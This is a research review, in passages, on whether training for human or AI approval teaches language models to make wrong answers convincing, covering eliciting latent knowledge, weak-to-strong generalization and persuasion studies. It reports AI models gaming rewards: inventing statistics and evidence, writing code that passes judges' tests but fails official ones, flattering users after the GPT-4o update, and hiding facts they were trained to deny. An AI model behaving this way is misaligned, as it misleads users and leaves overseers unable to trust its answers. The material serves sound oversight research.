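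Another post, *ELK Proposal*, contains an example of such a reporter. It proposed making the AI do part of its thinking inside a simulated human mind, in the hope that the AI would have to translate its knowledge honestly to use that mind. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a counterexample in which the system shows the simulated person footage from imaginary extra cameras. This footage is accurate during training. In some harder cases the tampering would have fooled those cameras too, so the simulated person believes the diamond is safe while the predictor knows it is gone. The resulting wrong answer is based on the imaginary footage, so it isn't simply what a real observer would have concluded from the real video.

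The objection matters for detecting bad reporters, because a developer who searches a reporter for signs that it is modelling people could miss a bad one that reasons in some other way. She could even miss a true human simulator, because training might produce a version too scrambled for any such test to recognise, as the Alignment Research Center points out. But the objection doesn't remove the problem with labels. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* accepts that the more human biases show through in the training data, the more likely a model is to learn to predict what people think.

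### Strong models trained on weak labels

The vault example shows how training could go wrong, but not how often it does. The limits of people's labels also don't have to limit the model. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before anyone rewards it, so the labels may only need to indicate which task it should do.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a weak model in the place of the human. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, they trained the same large model on true labels to find out how well it could do, and compared the three:

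performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model with true labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the large model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the large model. If the student were also right only 60% of the time, it would have recovered none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Gap recovered with the best improvements |
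|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with a weak supervisor and the largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models are closer in size | Higher when each of several models trains the next larger one |
| Predicting human preferences for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 30–40%, but only by using true labels to decide when to stop |

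Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, so wrong labels didn't set a hard limit. But the results were worst on the preference task, which is the closest of the three to RLHF. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that surpass people.

The improvement on language tasks came from an extra training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. It didn't help on some tasks, and it slightly hurt smaller students.

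Under plain training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered roughly another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks and 5 on the preference task, but a developer needs true labels to find the peak. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, also warns against training too long on weak labels and finds that the weak model's quality is one of the main limits on the strong model.

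Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues suspect that this won't hold for human supervisors, because models may be bad at predicting other models' mistakes but may become very good at predicting people, having learned from enormous amounts of human writing. If they're right, the problem may not shrink as models improve.

The researchers therefore made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to the end of every question. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap with plain training and about 5% with the confidence term, compared with roughly 20% and 80% on the original questions. In a simpler test, a student that could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly hardly improved on the supervisor, but it did much better when the researchers replaced those errors with the same number of random ones. So how much a model improves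 on its judge seems to depend less on how often the judge is wrong than on how easily the model can predict the judge's mistakes.

The experiments leave out persuasion. The supervisor labelled fixed examples that the student couldn't influence, and the experiments didn't include training a model against the resulting reward models. Many of the language tasks also resemble material that was probably in the models' training data, which may have made their knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

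The reporter is trained with correct labels, but only on easy questions, and one smaller experiment comes closer to that setup. After training on easy chess puzzles, models did no better on the hardest puzzles than without it, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, however, training large models on easy examples often helped with hard ones.

### Finding the right answer inside the model

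A model might also give the judge's answer while still representing the correct one internally. To study this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The models answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question, but followed plausible, mistaken rules when the name "Bob" appeared. With "Bob" in the question, a model checking an addition would accept a result whose first digit was one too high, and a model asked whether one sentence contradicted another would base its answer on words such as "not" and "never".

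The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In the hardest test, they trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe that tracked Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one that tracked Alice's correct answers scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, which recovers about three-quarters of the difference. Without the jump in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

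Probes in the middle layers of the network usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Both kinds of probe fitted Alice's questions, because there the truth and the model's answer were the same. This is a small version of the vault problem, with the model's own output in place of the human's belief. To deal with it, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer in which a probe did nearly as well on the training questions as the best layer's probe.

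The experiment was made easier by the fact that the same model had learned the correct answers for Alice, so it certainly had the knowledge. A model trained only on human verdicts would not have had that training on the questions people get wrong, although a developer could still train probes on easy questions whose answers she could confirm. A probe that can't supply the right answer may still give a warning. A detector built on the probes' outputs separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's almost perfectly on most datasets, although it had not seen any of Bob's questions before.

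Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as that the user was a woman, while denying that they knew it. In the most effective techniques for uncovering the fact, an auditor wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. This often revealed the fact without any need to look inside the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona within the model, which can use the model's internal states directly, without a separate program to interpret them. The persona must also learn from examples, so one would still need to know whether it had learned to report the truth or only what its trainers would accept.

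*MechELK* (2026) combines methods for locating knowledge in a network, testing whether it affects the output, and eliciting it. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This is encouraging, but researchers can count such cases only if they already know which answers are wrong, which nobody knows in the vault example.

### Training without human labels

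If predictable human errors are what teach a model to imitate its judge, a developer could try leaving the judge out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples. Their method looks for a set of labels that the model finds coherent, and scores each set as

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

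Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. The penalty for contradictions stops the method from giving every example the same label, since two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the others make most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally when it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

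On a test of common misconceptions and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, this method worked about as well as training on the true labels. On judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it beat training on labels from individual people. The standard there was the majority vote of four people, so the method reproduced a shared human opinion better than training on individual labels did, but this doesn't show that it went beyond human judgment.

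A better test of whether a model can outperform its human judges was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples, and their labels for the training examples were 53.8% accurate, little better than chance. The model reached 80% accuracy when trained on its own labels, the same as when trained on true ones, and did clearly worse when trained on the human labels. So the human labels limited the model's performance in this case, even though it already had the ability to do better.

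The method can only bring out concepts that are already salient to the model. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. Nothing in the poems could reveal that preference, so people must still specify what they want whenever it isn't the obvious reading of the task.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth. A mistaken observer's beliefs can be perfectly consistent, and a model that predicts people well could infer them from one another as easily as it could the facts. Christiano and colleagues raised the same difficulty for consistency checks on the reporter. The test of common misconceptions is some evidence against this worry, because the search found the truth rather than what people tend to believe. But the truth about common misconceptions is widely available in writing, unlike the truth about an undetectable theft.

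*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for why such methods work. When a few labels are compatible with many possible rules, a preference for coherence selects the rule that is simplest to describe under the pretrained model. According to the theory, the pretrained model should be used to measure simplicity because it is the best available approximation of the process that generated the data, and the procedure is partly supervised because some labels still have to come from outside. If "what people would say" is simpler under the pretrained model than "what is true", the same preference would select the human simulator.

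Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tried their method on a commercial model. They used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so they measure approval and don't show which assistant was right more often.

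## Has training for approval made wrong answers more convincing?

To answer this, researchers have to measure approval and correctness separately, before and after training, preferably with people as judges. Wen and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind and found a large effect, but a later reanalysis found serious problems in half of the study. Older studies measured only what judges prefer, and their results show why researchers expected the effect.

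### Convincing agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one and asking for a comment. For each misconception, they had a model write 4,096 replies that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then compared the selected replies with truthful ones.

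In the first comparison, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the replies. This reward model had itself been trained partly on human preferences. It scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher in 45% of cases.

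Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd-workers to choose, without using the internet, between the sycophantic reply and the correction with an explanation. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes came from reading a good argument for something false, not from being flattered.

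The effect of training was less clear. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's errors. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, some forms of sycophancy became rarer. The models date from 2023, and the study is now mainly of historical interest. It established that a judge could prefer a convincing error to the truth, but it didn't establish whether training had taught models to write such errors.

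### The experiment with human judges

Wen and colleagues trained two models with seven billion parameters each. One, based on Llama 2, answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answer. The wrong option was always the one that had received the most votes from earlier readers. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs. Both models began by imitating examples and then went through reinforcement learning.

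For the story questions, the researchers trained two versions with different reward models. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 judgments that people in an earlier study had made about answers and arguments, with no time limit. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for a hurried human check.

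The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. For each task, they assessed answers to 250 questions from the model before training and the model after it. They didn't know which version had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had dismissed candidates who did badly in a trial round, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, so these judges were probably harder to fool than average.

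| Measure | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Correctness | little change | little change | little change |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up being wrong more than half the time.

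One can also work out roughly where the extra approval came from. A judge's verdict is wrong when she approves a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, then

rise in approved wrong answers = (rise in approval + rise in wrong verdicts) / 2

rise in approved correct answers = (rise in approval − rise in wrong verdicts) / 2

with everything measured as a share of all answers. For programs, this gives an increase of about 14 points in approved wrong answers and none in approved correct ones. For stories with the general reward, the figures are 8.4 and 1.0. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approved correct answers fell by 4.8. Skill at arguing could have helped correct answers too, but in this experiment nearly all of the benefit went to wrong ones.

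The judges put in about as much effort after the model was trained as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is strong for the stories (p = 0.003 for both rewards) but borderline for the programs (p = 0.049), which had only ten judges.

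The judges' written explanations partly show what had changed. Before training, the model often invented evidence unrelated to its answer, or switched from defending one option to defending the other. Afterwards, the evidence it invented was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied more on running a few tests of their own, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before training had passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was easier to read and failed the judge's first test.

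In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct and had judges assess 160 of the questions. This time accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. On the stories, the model picked the right answer more often but argued for it badly, because its arguments weren't rewarded, and many judges said they were unsure. These results support the view that the original rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, made the errors convincing.

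### What the model could not read

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported on the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had wanted to build on the experiment, and at first they reproduced its pattern on the story questions, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original researchers had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

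A possible explanation is in the training code, which cut every story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words). The stories average about 5,000 tokens, and Llama 2 can process about 4,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in most cases they didn't. The reward models were given the question, the two options, the answer and the argument, but none of the story, so they couldn't check quotations or detect missing scenes.

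Under these conditions, the model loses no reward by always giving the same letter, and the easiest way for it to earn a higher reward is to argue better. These conditions also make the experiment a poor test of what happens when a model knows more than its judge, because the model saw less than a tenth of the average story during training, while a human judge could read about a fifth of it in three minutes.

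Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model, making three main changes. They used Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts; they gave the full story to both the model and the reward model; and they had the model reason step by step before answering. This time reward and accuracy rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

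The reanalysis shows that accuracy can rise in this kind of training, which is good evidence that the original result doesn't describe RLHF in general. But it covers only one of the three settings, and it included no new human study, so it didn't measure the false positive rate, which is what the judges' results were about. The remaining wrong answers may have become more convincing to people even as the model became more accurate.

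The effects of the changes are also hard to separate. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the step-by-step reasoning but went back to shortened stories and a reward model that had no access to them. Accuracy was much lower than with full stories, so the missing text mattered. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so something else must have contributed to it, perhaps the older model or the lack of reasoning. The researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

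The reanalysis casts less doubt on the programming results. The study's code cut off the problem description in about 30% of cases, and some correct solutions may have been too long for the model to finish. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Although this half of the study had the sounder training set-up, it had only ten judges and a borderline statistical result. Its reward also came from two easy tests rather than a reward model trained on people's preferences.

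### The reply, and what survives

Chandna and colleagues published their analysis alongside a reply from the original researchers. The researchers point out that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also say they deliberately left the story out of the reward model, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

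The argument about the reward model has some force, since the worry is about judges who can't check everything. The argument about shortened texts is weaker. Better feedback won't help a model find an answer if it never received the relevant part of the story, and that is a different problem from a judge being unable to check the answer.

A narrower finding still holds. As the approval formula shows, approval can rise through accuracy or persuasion, and a model that can't find the right answer can raise it only through persuasion. The story model was close to that position but perhaps not quite in it, because its accuracy rose in the control run, where correctness earned the reward and the stories were presumably shortened in the same way. So it had some room to become more accurate, but the reward models did little to encourage that.

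The results from human judges also still hold, because the flaws were in how the models were trained and the judges' verdicts were real. The story model had learned to write arguments that a reward model scored highly without access to the story, and those arguments also persuaded people who could read it. This wasn't guaranteed, since tricks learned against an automatic reward might have looked silly to a person.

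The missing text may help explain a puzzling result from the original study. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did hardly better than chance on their own RLHF models. A probe can detect an error only if the model represents that error somewhere, and a model that is guessing may have no such representation.

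### An AI judge without an answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, deliberately put a model in a similar position. A four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its usual reasoning, so it was right only 21% of the time. The same model then judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, and training made the accepted answers more likely. Zhou checked all the answers against the correct ones but did not use the results in the judging or the training.

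After two rounds of training for approval, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge had accepted about 96% of correct answers from the start, so that rate had little room to rise. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, which shrank the gap between the rates for correct and wrong answers from 0.31 to 0.06. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the true answer, accuracy rose by about three points, and the difference between approval and accuracy hardly changed.

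Judges that had played no part in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The false positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen judge more than three times the size of the trained model. When three judges from different families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Using that agreement as the training reward taught the model to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted had become shorter on average, so it wasn't simply favoring longer answers.

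How far approval can run ahead of accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. With p for accuracy, and a and b for the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers,

approval − accuracy = (1 − p) × b − p × (1 − a)

and since b can't exceed 1, the difference can't exceed 1 − p. This is only arithmetic, because approval can't go above 100%. What Zhou adds is a measurement of how close training comes to that limit.

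| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible excess of approval over accuracy | Excess after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| School mathematics, 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Related mathematics problems, 4B model, with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Questions about common misconceptions, 4B model | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

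The contrast between the mathematics rows resembles what happened when Chandna and colleagues repaired the story experiment. When a model has what it needs to answer correctly, there is much less room for undeserved approval. This is reassuring for tasks that models already do well, but models still make many mistakes on the hardest tasks, where human judges also need the most help.

The effect isn't inevitable, either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a larger Gemma model as both student and judge, the gap between approval and accuracy widened in only three of five runs. The effect can also appear without any training. Zhou had a small model write up to 16 programs per problem and choose the one it rated most likely to be correct. With more programs to choose from, the amount by which approval exceeded actual success grew from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that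 passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

The judge still had a false positive rate of 72% when it was told to recompute the answer and reject when in doubt. The rate dropped to about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the proposed one. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer did equally well, and its verdicts remained reliable throughout training when Zhou used them as the reward.

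The remedy worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, and the answers it saw had misled it. It works less well for judges that can't solve the problems. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first helped larger judges but slightly hurt the smallest one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs a final answer that can be compared exactly, so in this form it doesn't extend to essays or medical advice.

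*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares training on an AI judge's verdicts with training on true labels. A model with 1.5 billion parameters became about five points more accurate when trained on true labels but didn't improve when trained on the judge's verdicts, so the judge was responsible for the lack of progress. For a model a third of that size, neither reward produced a detectable improvement within 150 steps. Flat accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model has been learning to persuade, because the model may be unable to learn the task in that time under any reward.

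*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that when a judge rewarded a wrong answer to a factual question, the model memorised that answer for that question alone. Mistaken rejections spread much further. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model then refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions. It still got 94% right when the researchers blocked "I don't know" as an answer, so it hadn't forgotten them. Naming a capital involves little argument, which may be why the model didn't acquire a general habit of being convincingly wrong. A habit of inventing statistics would probably carry over more easily, because an invented statistic can support almost any conclusion.

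### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Zhou, like Wen and colleagues, trained only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. A related problem appeared in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to the model GPT-4o made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began a full withdrawal three days later.

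OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It published no measurement of how much each change contributed or of whether the model's answers had become less accurate.

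The episode is evidence about user ratings, which differ from the verdicts of paid evaluators. A user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a reply to her own question, often about her own life, and nobody has asked her whether the reply is correct. The judges in the story experiment had no personal stake in the answer and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish the two. They accept that training on user feedback has led released systems to mislead people, but they don't think the original experiment provides much evidence about how far ordinary RLHF with hired annotators does the same. OpenAI's account suggests that some reward signals work against flattery, though it doesn't explain what its primary signal was.

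User approval also affected the decision to release the update. Before the launch, OpenAI's usual automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users had responded positively.

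## Do people catch fewer wrong answers as models improve?

Training experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself. The prediction that follows from the argument for a ceiling is broader: as models become more capable, people will accept their wrong answers about as readily as their correct ones. Some large studies find that more capable models change people's minds more, but this doesn't confirm the prediction, because a model can become more persuasive without its wrong answers becoming any harder to tell from right ones.

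### Persuasiveness and the approval gap

Suppose a model argues for the correct answer on half of a set of questions and for a wrong answer on the other half. Its general persuasiveness is the average of a and b, the rates at which people accept its correct and its wrong answers. The approval gap is the difference between them. In this constructed example, two possible successors to an old model are equally persuasive:

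| Model | a | b | Persuasiveness | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Successor that gains more when it is right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Successor that gains more when it is wrong | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

The reward for accuracy therefore rises by 50% with one successor and falls by 50% with the other. We can't distinguish the two successors using a study that reports only how much a model sways people.

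### More wrong answers to catch

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from three families: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve from the open BLOOM project. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't cover newer models.

The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble words, name the largest city within a given distance of another city, answer science questions and transform information, for example by adjusting a conference schedule. The researchers phrased every question 15 ways and used simple rules to sort about 4.2 million answers into correct, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, excuses and text that didn't address the question.

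Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than raw models, but also many more wrong answers, because they had largely stopped avoiding questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models generally didn't avoid the hardest questions more often than easier ones.

When a model avoids fewer questions, more errors can get past people, even if the model gets more questions right and people catch the same share of its wrong answers. Suppose an early model gets 20 of 100 hard questions right, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, while a later one gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. If people accept 30% of the wrong answers from each, they accept 6 from the early model and about 14 from the later one.

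Approval-based training could produce this shift. If a judge never approves a non-answer, a model that replaces non-answers with wrong guesses gains b for each one. Zhou and colleagues say that developers have usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Of its nine pairs of otherwise identical raw and further-trained models, only the three LLaMA pairs involve RLHF. In the BLOOM pairs, the further training used examples of many tasks and no human preferences.

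To find out how well people check answers, the researchers ran a separate survey. Participants, mostly non-experts recruited online, marked each output as correct, avoidant or wrong, or said they were unsure. Another survey had rated each question's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120, for example, was rated about 35%.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe region, a range of easy questions on which models seldom err and people seldom miss the errors. They found one only for easy additions and for a somewhat wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. On the other tasks, people accepted too many wrong answers even when the questions were easy. People could tell which questions were harder, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the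 answers*, participants typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for correct ones.

The study compares how often different models are wrong and measures how often people miss errors. But it breaks down the survey results by difficulty, not by model, so it doesn't show whether people miss more errors from newer models. José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, told *Nature* that humans "are not able to supervise these models". That claim goes further than the survey results, because people who miss 10% to 40% of errors still catch most of them. Their feedback can teach a model a good deal, provided they accept correct answers much more often than wrong ones.

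Separating the results by difficulty was still a good decision, because an overall rate can mislead when models change. Suppose people accept 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 40% of wrong answers to hard ones. An old model makes 50 errors of each kind, and people accept 25 of the 100. A new model makes 5 easy errors and 25 hard ones, and people accept 10.5 of the 30 on average. People now accept fewer than half as many wrong answers, but the false positive rate has risen from 25% to 35%. It rose only because a larger share of the errors are on hard questions, since people are as good at spotting errors as before and the model is no more persuasive.

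Real models may not follow this pattern. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty and kept failing some easy ones, which would raise the overall share of wrong answers that people catch. The reward for accuracy depends on the share they catch at each level of difficulty, so a comparison between models has to hold difficulty fixed.

One possible reason people don't reject more answers as questions get harder is that they rely more on an answer's fluency and structure. In three rounds of evaluation, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025, *Plausibility as Failure*) found that evaluators did this as the tasks became denser, and let well-formed errors pass. But the form on which evaluators recorded their judgments also changed each round, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the tasks.

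Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) thought the *Nature* study was careful but already dated. It left out models that reason step by step before answering, and one expert, Pablo Haya Coll, saw a clear improvement when he tried some of its example questions on o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. Zhou and colleagues in effect replied with dozens of examples in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models showed the same faults. Neither set of examples is a systematic test, and both concern the models' errors, not how often people catch them.

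### Arguing for right and wrong answers

An experiment with quiz takers comes closer to measuring the gap, because the same people heard arguments for both correct and wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten questions each on trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers per question. Of these people, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 354 with another participant.

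The experiment randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one on each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web. This is a form of consultancy in which the judge has good reason to be careful.

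A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader. It had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those in the main study on the trivia and illusion questions both studies used. The approval gaps in this table are the differences between their averages.

| Persuader | Followed when arguing for the correct answer | Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | Approval gap |
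|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all questions | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 points |
| Paid humans, all questions | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 points |
| DeepSeek v3, shared questions | 91.9% | 34.7% | 57.2 points |
| Paid humans, shared questions | 89.8% | 28.2% | 61.5 points |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans for both right and wrong answers, but its advantage was about three times as large for wrong ones. DeepSeek had a statistically significant advantage only for wrong answers. So in both comparisons, the gap in approval between right and wrong answers was narrower with the AI persuader than with the human ones.

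The narrowing may only reflect limited room for improvement, even though it looks like support for the worry. People already followed human persuaders 85% of the time when those persuaders argued for the correct answer, so Claude couldn't add much. Measured by the share of rejections it removed, Claude did better when arguing for correct answers, cutting rejections of them by 23% and rejections of wrong answers by 16%. DeepSeek cut them by 21% and 9%. This pattern can shrink the gap but not reverse it, and there is no sign in these results that either model had techniques that work especially well for wrong answers.

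The effect on accuracy was large in both directions. People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised it to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%. In the follow-up study, people were right 75.3% of the time when they worked alone, 83.6% with a truthful DeepSeek and 57.8% with a deceptive one.

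Because Claude argued for the correct answer only about half the time, its quiz takers were right roughly 69% of the time overall, slightly less often than people who had no help. Real models are usually right more than half the time. If people responded in the same way, they would start to benefit once Claude argued for the correct answer on more than about 55% of questions. If it did so on 80% of questions, they would be right about 77% of the time, which is better than they did alone but worse than the 80% they would get by always accepting Claude's answer.

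With two options, following a truthful persuader is the same as answering correctly, so the two rates should be equal. But the reported accuracy in those cases is six or seven points lower than the rate at which people followed the advice. If the gaps are calculated from accuracy instead, Claude's is 37.5 points and the human persuaders' is 40.4. Claude's gap is still smaller, but by about three points rather than seven, so the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

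### Judges who learn from experience

Quiz takers became less willing to follow the AI persuaders as the quiz went on. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed human persuaders, but the rate at which they followed Claude then fell by about one point per question. DeepSeek started about 7 points above the human level and lost 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders' effectiveness did not change during the quiz.

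Most of the decline came from wrong answers. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, the rate fell by 1.58 points per question. When it argued for a correct one, the rate fell by 0.45, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Over the nine steps from the first question to the last, these slopes would widen the approval gap by about ten points, which is more than the difference between Claude and the human persuaders. Liu and colleagues also found that people followed Claude 60.5% of the time after they had remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such difference with human persuaders.

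The researchers conclude that people learned to discount the AI's arguments after seeing that it was unreliable. This is plausible, but people who catch one error probably know more than average, so they would have followed Claude less often anyway. The quiz also gave people unusually strong reasons to be suspicious, because Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time and some of these answers were obviously wrong. Someone who relies on a model that is right 95% of the time gets far fewer warnings. The persuaders also couldn't learn from the quiz takers' reactions, whereas a model trained on approval adapts to its judge.

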